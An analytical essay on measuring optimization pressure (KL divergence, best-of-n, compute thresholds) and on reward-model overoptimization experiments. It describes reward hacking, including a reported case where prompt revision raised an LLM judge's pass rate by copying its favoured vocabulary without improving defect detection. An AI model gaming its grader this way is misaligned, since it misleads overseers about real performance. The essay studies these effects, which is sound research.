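The KL divergence is less than 6 bits because best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as before, and the ratio $64u^{63}$ reaches 64 only at the very top of the range. Every answer below that contributes less than 6 bits, and the lowest-ranked winners contribute the least, so the average is 4.58 bits.

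Bits of selection have no such ceiling, because they depend on where the winner falls in the distribution of blind draws. A winner in the top thousandth scores about 10 bits. A single blind draw averages 1 nat. The winner's score is the largest of $n$ such scores, so it averages $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ nats. For 64 candidates, that is 4.74 nats, or 6.84 bits.

As the number of candidates grows, the differences between the columns approach constants, with the KL divergence 1.44 bits below $\log_2 n$ and the expected bits of selection 0.83 bits above it. These constants matter little in a comparison of 5 bits with 50. But the 2.3 bits between the two measures correspond to nearly a fivefold difference in the number of candidates, so a comparison of two systems at similar levels has to use the same measure for both.

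### What a KL budget can buy

KL divergence has a useful link to the score. Suppose that proxy scores under the base policy follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who describe a limit on KL divergence as a constraint on optimization pressure, give a short proof of how much a budget of $K$ nats can raise the average. It starts from an inequality that holds for any function $f$ of the answer:

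$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

This follows from writing the last average as an average over $\pi$ of $e^f \pi_0/\pi$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and here the average of the logarithms is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]$ minus the KL divergence.

Now let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the score and $t$ is any positive number. For a bell curve, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{t(R-\mu)}] = e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. If $G$ is the gain in average score, the inequality becomes $tG \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, or

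$$G \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is true for every $t$, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Substituting it gives

$$G \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The 3.17 nats of best-of-64 can therefore raise the average by at most 2.52σ. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) approximate the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve as $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$ standard deviations above the mean. For 64 draws that is 2.34σ, or 93% of the maximum. A policy that shifted the whole curve upwards without changing its shape would reach the full 2.52σ. Best-of-64 falls short because it also narrows the curve, which increases the KL divergence without raising the average.

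The ceiling grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the ceiling from 2.52σ to 5.04σ takes four times the divergence, 12.7 nats, and raises the best-of-n equivalent from 64 to nearly 900,000.

How much a KL divergence of $K$ can raise the score depends on the tails of the score distribution. Mroueh shows that the limit holds whenever the tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and that somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to $K$, so the same divergence can raise the score further. For scores between 0 and some maximum, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the limit $\sqrt{K/2}$ times the maximum. Above 2 nats, this limit exceeds the score's whole range, so it no longer rules anything out.

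A larger budget also doesn't guarantee more of the true objective. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the proxy comes from $M$ human comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to each prompt. The true gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ however large $K$ becomes, because the comparisons contain limited information about what people want. Nats beyond roughly $\ln(pM)$ still count as pressure but can't improve the guarantee.

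### Equal KL, unequal pressure

Two policies at the same KL divergence have not necessarily undergone the same optimization pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL to achieve similar results. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They found clean trends within each method but warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

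A policy can change in ways unrelated to the score. Suppose a model begins its answers with one of 24 equally likely opening phrases, none of which affects the grader. If training makes it always use the same phrase, its KL divergence from the base policy is $\ln 24$, or 3.18 nats. This is about the same divergence as best-of-64 sampling produces, but the score is unchanged.

The opposite also happens, because a small change in the right place can matter a great deal. Suppose a coding model writes code that merely recognizes the tests in 1% of tasks, and training raises this to 10%. If everything else about its behaviour stays the same, the KL divergence is only 0.14 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. (Small KL divergences can also hide rare disasters, which matters for any danger threshold.)

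Even when all the KL divergence goes toward raising the score, the best-of-n equivalent depends on whether one matches KL divergence, win rate or number of draws. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method that keeps drawing candidates until one reaches a fixed score. If a draw succeeds with probability $w$, the method's KL divergence is $\ln(1/w)$, it needs $1/w$ draws on average, and its win rate, the probability that its answer beats a fresh draw from the base policy, is $1 - w/2$. The win rate of best-of-n is $n/(n+1)$. When $w$ is 4.2%, the method matches best-of-64 in KL divergence and best-of-47 in win rate, and it needs 24 draws on average.

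The number of candidates can also overstate the optimization pressure. Aminian and colleagues study a softened version of best-of-n that picks among the candidates at random, with a preference for higher scores. If the preference is so strong that the highest score always wins, this is ordinary best-of-n. But if there is no preference, drawing 64 candidates applies no pressure at all, because the method returns one of them purely at random.

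Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning both optimize it directly. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against KL divergence, though not identical. Raw scores have incompatible units, but each can be converted to the number of draws from the base policy whose best score would, on average, match the new average score. By this measure, the model with the fixed opening phrase is equivalent to best-of-1, meaning no selection, which seems right.

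### Distance and damage

Even if KL divergence can't compare the effort of different methods, it might still rank their danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) tests this idea on three ways of optimizing a language model: training its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that it uses repeatedly. Wahi proves that if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width $M$, moving $K$ nats from the base policy can change the average gap between proxy and true objective by at most $M\sqrt{K/2}$. This is only an upper bound, so a method that can move further from the base policy doesn't necessarily do more damage.

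His counterexample has three outputs, all worthless and equally likely under the base policy, and a proxy that mistakenly gives the second one a score of 1. It compares two classes of policies, each containing the base policy and one other. The other policy has probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 in the first class, and 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 in the second. The first class reaches 0.280 nats from the base and the second only 0.013, yet the largest gap between proxy and true value is 0.33 in the first class and 0.40 in the second. The gap is larger in the second class because its added policy makes the wrongly scored output more likely. The added policy in the first class makes that output less likely, so the largest gap there is the base policy's own.

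Wahi also works through an example with five outputs, using a limited family of policies to represent prompt revision. The base policy earns an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare outputs, the policy with the highest proxy score has a true reward of 0.60. When the proxy overrates the most common output, the policy with the highest proxy score has a true reward of 0.04. The KL divergence from the base policy, calculated from his probabilities, is 1.22 nats in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so in this example the policy that moved further from the base had the higher true reward.

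These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often distance misleads in practice. But Wahi also reports a case from production. One language model had to find defects and explain its reasoning, and another judged whether the explanations matched a reference. An automated revision of the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to score well, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

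The two pass rates give a rough estimate of the pressure. Merging all outputs into "pass" and "fail" cannot raise the KL divergence, so the revised prompt shifted the model's output distribution by at least 0.72 nats, assuming the mix of tasks stayed the same. Measured by proxy score, the revision was equivalent to about best-of-6. If each attempt under the old prompt passed independently 23.1% of the time, six attempts would include at least one pass 79% of the time. The pressure was modest, and it produced no measured improvement in finding defects.

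The length of a prompt revision can't replace these figures, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour far more than a long addition.

### What an ad ranker or trading system would need

Language models are unusually well suited to KL divergence because they assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, and their developers can keep the earlier version for comparison. An agent's KL divergence accumulates step by step over a long task. Outsiders often can't see the probabilities of a model that runs on a company's servers, so they may be unable to calculate the divergence.

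An ad ranker that sorts by predicted value always shows the same ad when given the same person and the same candidates. If its predecessor worked the same way, the KL divergence for a single decision is either zero, when both choose the same ad, or infinite, when they choose different ads, because the predecessor gave the new choice a probability of zero. To have a meaningful KL divergence, the ranker needs a stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses partly at random, and a predecessor that could have shown any ad the new ranker shows.

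Some systems explore at random, but then the KL divergence can depend mostly on how much they explore. Suppose the old ranker showed a random ad from a list of 1,000 in 1% of cases, and the new ranker always picks an ad that the old one showed only when exploring. The KL divergence is $\ln 100{,}000$, or 11.5 nats. If the old ranker had explored in 0.1% of cases, the divergence would be 13.8 nats for the same new ranker.

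An analyst could instead pool all users and compare the overall mix of ads. This avoids the infinities but misses most of what the ranker does. If half of all users saw ad A and half saw ad B, and the new ranker swaps the two groups, every decision has changed, but the KL divergence between the old and new pooled mixes is zero.

Trading systems have the same difficulty with quantities. The KL divergence between a strategy that always buys 500 shares and one that always buys 600 is infinite. If both add normally distributed noise to their orders with a standard deviation of 100 shares, the divergence is 0.5 nats. With a standard deviation of 10 shares it is 50 nats, although the average orders are still 500 and 600. Access to a new market also makes the divergence infinite, because the predecessor could never have traded there. Wahi therefore recommends holding the environment and the available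 actions fixed, and reporting any change to them separately.

Everyone would also have to agree on which earlier version to compare against, because the KL divergences between successive versions don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last. Suppose each of ten updates shifts a bell curve of scores upwards by 0.3σ. Each version is 0.045 nats from the one before it, for a sum of 0.45 nats, but the last version is 4.5 nats from the original. A firm that retrains its ranker every day could therefore report a very small or a very large KL divergence, depending on whether it compares today's ranker with yesterday's or last year's.

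The equivalent based on proxy score has weaker requirements. The analyst must be able to sample from a baseline, such as random eligible ads or random orders of a stated size, but the system being measured can be fully deterministic. The analyst then finds how many baseline candidates it takes to match the system's average score. That number still depends on the baseline, but it doesn't become infinite just because two versions of the system differ on one ad.

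## Compute and information as measures of search effort

Search compute measures the work a system does to find a result, while bits of selection and KL divergence describe how far its results or behaviour moved from a baseline. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. The count covers the operations used to generate and evaluate candidates, whether in training or when making a decision.

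Compute is an attractive common unit because ad rankers, trading systems and language-model agents all run on chips. Counting operations requires no ranking of outcomes and no base policy, and the count stays finite even when a ranker is deterministic.

Engineers can also measure training compute fairly well. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of estimating the compute used in a training run. One multiplies the speed of the chips by the hours they ran and the share of their capacity that was used. The other counts about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is much smaller than the differences in what a given amount of compute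 achieves.

### A million tries or twenty

Suppose a program has to find a particular string of 20 binary digits. If it learns only whether a whole guess is right, random guessing takes $2^{20}$ tries on average, or about a million. If it gets feedback on five digits at a time, it needs at most 4 × 32 = 128 tries. If it can check each digit separately, 20 checks are enough, because a digit that isn't 0 must be 1. All three searches end at the same string and score the same 20 bits of selection.

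Doubling the length of the string raises the blind search to about a trillion tries and the digit-by-digit search to 40. An extra bit can therefore double the compute or add a single step. As with Legg's smooth slope, nobody can convert operations into bits without knowing what feedback the problem gives.

Extra compute can also fail to improve results. *The Price of Reasoning (2026)* tested language models on translation, using about 18,100 sentence pairs. Letting the models write out their reasoning first made them much more expensive to run, and their translations scored slightly over one percentage point lower on an automatic quality measure.

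### Paying for search in advance

A system can do its search during training instead of at the moment of decision, which is known as amortization. For each move in training, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations. This search took about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, according to Erben and colleagues. Adjusting the neural network to learn from it took only about $10^{11}$, some 500 times fewer. After training, the network can suggest a move in a single pass, without searching. Counting only the operations in that pass would miss nearly all the search behind the move.

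*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), for example, trains a small language model to suggest concepts that guide a larger model's attempts at a problem. Scoring the suggestions during training requires 1,024 full answers and 1,024 calls to a judge per problem, which take up more than nine-tenths of the training time. Once trained, the small model adds one call, which takes little compute, to the attempts the larger model would have made anyway.

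*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the trade-off as dividing a compute budget between training and answering queries. If training takes $T$ operations and the finished model then answers $N$ queries at $s$ operations each, the total is $T + Ns$ operations. Adding one operation to each query adds $N$ operations to the total, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the answers at least $N$ times as much as one more training operation would.

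This helps a developer divide up a budget, but it doesn't settle how much compute to attribute to one decision. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training took about $10^{25}$ operations. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes $2 \times 10^{15}$. If the model writes five billion such answers before its owner retires it, each answer's share of the training is another $2 \times 10^{15}$. The compute behind one answer is then $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations if we count only generation, $4 \times 10^{15}$ if we add a share of the training, or about $10^{25}$ if we add all of it. The second figure would fall if the model wrote more answers, even though this answer would be the same.

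Most of a language model's training compute goes toward learning to predict existing text rather than searching for high proxy scores. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as that first stage. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, later training took about 20% of the total compute. Total training compute is therefore a poor guide to how hard a developer optimized for any particular proxy.

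### Exchange rates between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early measurement of how training compute trades off against search compute. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, using AlphaZero, which learns from self-play and search much as AlphaGo Zero does. On a 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, down to a search of a single position. At that rate, about 200 times as much training compute would replace the experiment's largest search, of 512 positions.

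Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search during play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might come up.

Within a single game, compute behaved roughly like the number of candidates in best-of-$n$ selection. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won, because the player with two-thirds of the draws has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. This is equivalent to best-of-$2n$ playing against best-of-$n$. Jones had no better explanation for the resemblance than serendipity, and it is only approximate. A player with ten times the compute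 would win 91% of the time in the random-number game, but about 95% of the time according to Jones's fitted curve.

The relationship between compute and results on one board doesn't hold on a board of a different size. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. At that rate, perfect play takes over 100,000 times as much compute on a 9×9 board as on a 3×3 board, and once play is perfect, more compute can't improve it on either board.

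Developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, now face the same choice. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared such models with ones trained to answer directly, at equal compute instead of equal size. The reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times longer. On general multiple-choice tasks, a direct model with 7 billion parameters used a fifth of the training compute of a reasoning model with 3 billion and reached about the same accuracy. On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models came close to the best accuracy available for their compute, and sometimes reached it. In *Think Right* (2025), training a model to shorten its reasoning saved 27.3% of the compute per question.

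*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified theoretical model in which a developer can either train on more data or search, by drawing more candidates and selecting among them with a reward model. Search works better when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, which it describes as imperfect: a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. For Hex, the weights can be taken from Jones's exchange rate, where a tenfold increase in search is worth about 0.85 of a tenfold increase in training. For the translation models, the weight on extra reasoning would have to be zero or negative. The sum may rank systems that do the same task, but every new task needs new weights, and finding them requires measuring the results that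 compute was supposed to stand in for.

### What one observation can unlock

Finding a 20-digit binary string can take about a million tries if each guess tests the whole string, but only 20 if each digit can be checked separately. Checking one digit yields a full bit of information, while a failed guess at the whole string rules out one possibility in a million, which is worth about a millionth of a bit. Information is therefore a second input to optimization, alongside compute, and a system can sometimes get it without any search.

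John Wentworth conjectured that one bit of observation can unlock at most one bit of optimization. He measured optimization by how many bits of an arbitrary goal a system can impose on the outcome, which is closer to control than to bits of selection. For example, a hidden coin toss might determine which position of a switch turns a light on. Someone who can't see the coin has no control over the light, but seeing it would give them one bit of control, the conjectured maximum.

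But the conjecture is false. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in $2^{50}$ attempts, or about once in $10^{15}$, and so conveys an average of about a billionth of a bit per attempt, while a sender who has seen the password conveys a million bits. Fifty bits of observation have added a million bits of control, and a longer message would make the ratio larger.

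Search can sometimes replace the observation. A machine that tries a billion passwords a second would try all $2^{50}$ in 13 days. But extra compute is almost useless if the lock shuts after three wrong attempts.

dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, accepts that there is no upper limit but stresses the conditions. The world has to contain a lock already, and the person with the key has to know what it opens. A stolen bank password is worth little to somebody who has never heard of banks. That background knowledge can take many more bits than the password, although regular rules compress well.

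A 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd seems to point the other way. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains it using entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the state of an environment. If an environment starts in state $X$ and a policy takes action $A$, the reduction in entropy obeys

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

The last term is the information that the action carries about the initial state, and $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction that any policy could achieve without observing that state. Each bit of reduction beyond this blind limit requires at least one bit of information. For example, earplugs reduce noise without measuring it, while noise-cancelling headphones do better by measuring the sound and producing its inverse. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* proves a similar bound, with a correction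 term, for reducing the KL divergence from a goal.

The password doesn't violate the theorem, because the blind limit allows the most favourable starting conditions, including ones in which the password never changes. A blind policy can then open the lock by always sending the same 50 bits, so the blind limit is already about a million bits. That is high enough to allow the result achieved by a sender who has seen a random password.

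Even when information and control balance overall, some bits of information can add much more control than others. In one of the essay's examples, a computer picks a random five-bit string and changes it to all zeros if the player guesses it. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. The best blind guess leaves 4.94 bits of entropy, and seeing the whole string lets the player remove all of it. The first bit the player sees removes only 0.09 bits of entropy, while the fifth removes 2.83.

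In deployed systems, private data and access rights can therefore matter more than chips. Two ad rankers with the same hardware can perform very differently if only one receives purchase histories. A language-model agent that finds an administrator's password in a file may be able to do far more damage, even though its search compute and policy stay the same. Anyone comparing systems has to list what each can observe and what its credentials let it do, separately from any count of operations.

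### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators use compute more narrowly, to identify the most advanced AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The threshold is the same in the consolidated text of July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can contest the presumption by demonstrating that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

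*Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is thus meant to track how a model compares with its competitors. That differs from a threshold for danger, since a model doesn't become safer when another company releases a better one.

Which operations to count is partly a matter of interpretation. Erben and colleagues recommend including any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that creates training inputs dependent on the model's current state. This rule would include AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Erben and colleagues would exclude a customer's search with the finished model because they consider it outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers.

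Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers this a serious gap. A capability that takes $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only $10^{24}$ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are hypothetical, but Jones's results show that extra compute at run time can replace some training compute, at least in Hex.

Other criticisms apply even to models that answer without any search. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that the compute thresholds in law have no clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues concede much of this but defend compute as the best measure available before deployment. They add that outsiders can potentially check it and that it tracks cost, so the rules fall on the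 companies with the most resources. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise defends compute as a pragmatic, indirect proxy for risk. Outside checks are still mostly hypothetical, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in existing regulation for verifying the training compute that companies report.

There is also little agreement on where to set the threshold. Among the proposed international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the threshold for an outright ban on training ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would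 probably pass the current threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The threshold seems defensible as a first filter, because the Commission can also designate a model below it. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. None of these can be worked out from a count of training operations. The rule covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission has not had to decide whether $10^{25}$ operations used to train an ad ranker or a trading system should cause the same concern.

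## Experiments that raise the pressure and measure the damage

Bits, nats and operations measure optimization pressure, but not whether it does harm. To test for harm, researchers need a setting where they can raise the pressure in steps and measure both the proxy and the true objective. Since 2022, they have built most of these settings from language models, with one model standing in for the people whose preferences the system is meant to satisfy.

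### A gold model in place of people

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy. Finding out what people think of the optimized answers takes many expensive human judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores.

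The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the team fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite, as they point out themselves.

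Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. On these curves, the gain declines gradually after the peak. At twice the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n keeps 83% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92%. The gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If best-of-n peaked at 5 nats, or about 400 candidates, it would take more than 20 nats, or 1.3 billion candidates, to do worse than no selection at all. The team tested nothing close to that many.

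Regressional Goodhart with bell-shaped noise can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The peak moved when the proxy changed. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score climbed higher and peaked later. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

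Collecting new labels during optimization should also move the peak. If developers split the optimization into $k$ equal rounds and train a new proxy before each, the formula for reinforcement learning puts the peak at $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times the KL divergence. With three rounds, the peak would come at nine times as many nats. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the team expected the formula to fail if the rounds were too short.

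### How much pressure the data can support

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment to find out how the peak depends on $M$, the number of training comparisons. Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the answers to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

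They then tried to predict this peak from $M$ using four curves, each with two adjustable constants. The table gives the share of the variation each curve explains ($R^2$) in four of their settings.

| Proxy and labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
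| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy settings, about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. Tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, gives more weight to sampled answers with higher proxy scores.

A logarithm clearly fits the results better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, so each doubling of the data adds only a little to the peak. The evidence for taking the square root of the logarithm is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$ is almost a straight line, and for the smallest proxy the two fit about equally well. With exact labels, the square root fits the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. Enlarging the dataset also meant adding prompts, and the smallest set covered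 just two, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts instead of more comparisons.

The square root comes from their theory, in which the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget. The $K$ part is the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ explained earlier. The $\log M$ part comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and only a fraction $p$ of those are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected score is just the average. The best anyone can do is to pick the top one of about $2pM$ known answers, and the highest of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. Limited knowledge therefore works like a cap on $n$.

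So the useful amount of pressure depends on how much information the optimizer has about the true objective. The budget of about $\log(pM)$ nats that Aouad and colleagues recommend is a rate of growth, not a precise setting. With 300,000 comparisons that are all relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), the upper limit on the gain stops rising at 13.3 nats, while the gain that the team can show how to achieve stops rising at 6.7. That range is equivalent to best-of-n with about 2,100 to 1.6 million candidates. If only 1% of the answers are relevant, both stopping points drop by 4.6 nats. The experiments didn't establish a precise setting either, since they stopped at 8 nats and mainly tested the dependence on $M$.

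The theory also predicts that the true score levels off, whereas in the experiments it fell. The proof assumes that the proxy gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the true score on average. A fall requires a proxy that makes worse use of its data, for instance by giving confident high scores to unfamiliar answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a limit on how much such errors can grow as a policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For best-of-n with a reward model trained on the base policy's answers, the limit works out to a factor of about $\sqrt{n/2}$, or 5.7 for 64 candidates.

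### Curves that don't rise and then fall

As pressure increases, the true objective may keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes these four patterns, calling the second reward hacking and its peak the hacking threshold. Its experiments used proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons with either none or a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of the curves rose and then fell. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was no selection.

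They also state a theorem that best-of-n has at most one turning point, whatever the true objective, as long as its values are bounded. If that were true, a developer who saw the true objective start to fall would know that more candidates could only make it worse. But the theorem is too strong, as a simple counterexample shows. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, or between the 99.9th and 99.9999th, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability

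$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 0.999999^n - 0.999^n.$$

This is 40% for one candidate and 61% for three. It drops to 5% at around 45 candidates, climbs to 99% at around 7,000, and is close to zero by ten million. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. The conclusion still holds if the true value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, which may be common. Without a reason to believe that, a good result at 7,000 candidates is little evidence of what will happen at ten million.

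In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) counted how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized in small reinforcement-learning environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions, and raised the pressure by making the agent's choices less random. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the mixtures and environments they picked, so it doesn't estimate the rate in deployed systems, but it shows that the fall is neither rare nor inevitable.

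Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the possible policies form a solid with flat sides. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this solid. If the proxy reward's direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's, moving along it raises both at first. Once the policy reaches a side, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

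For example, suppose the proxy gives one point for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, while the true objective gives one point for each unit of A but deducts half a point for each unit of B. The most direct way to raise the proxy is to increase A and B equally, which adds half a point to the true score for each unit of both. If A can't go above 1, the true score rises to 0.5 and then falls, even though neither formula has changed, because only B can still increase.

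Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop optimizing a proxy, given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Their rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model makes the true objective measurable, but it is also a model and has its own errors. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The team warn that individual questions are much noisier than the averages, but some of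 the "true" gains in the curves may be errors of this kind.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives more evidence of the problem. Its gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on pairs of Reddit stories and agreed with the voters on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its highest gold rating had the same opening line. A person reading several of them would presumably object, but the gold model compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize repetition across prompts. A different, larger model, comparing stories from policies trained in two different ways, picked the gold model's favourite in only 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive.

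Even a perfect gold model would miss some sources of harm. Gao and colleagues note that the labels people give can differ from what they want, and their design leaves out this mismatch. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

The language-model experiments also score single answers, so a bad answer gets a low score and has no further effect. An agent's bad command may delete a file that its next hundred steps depend on, and curves fitted to average scores can't show how large such a loss would be. The curves also don't bear directly on the proofs about catastrophe, where a few actions have enormous consequences.

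### The same reading on either side of the peak

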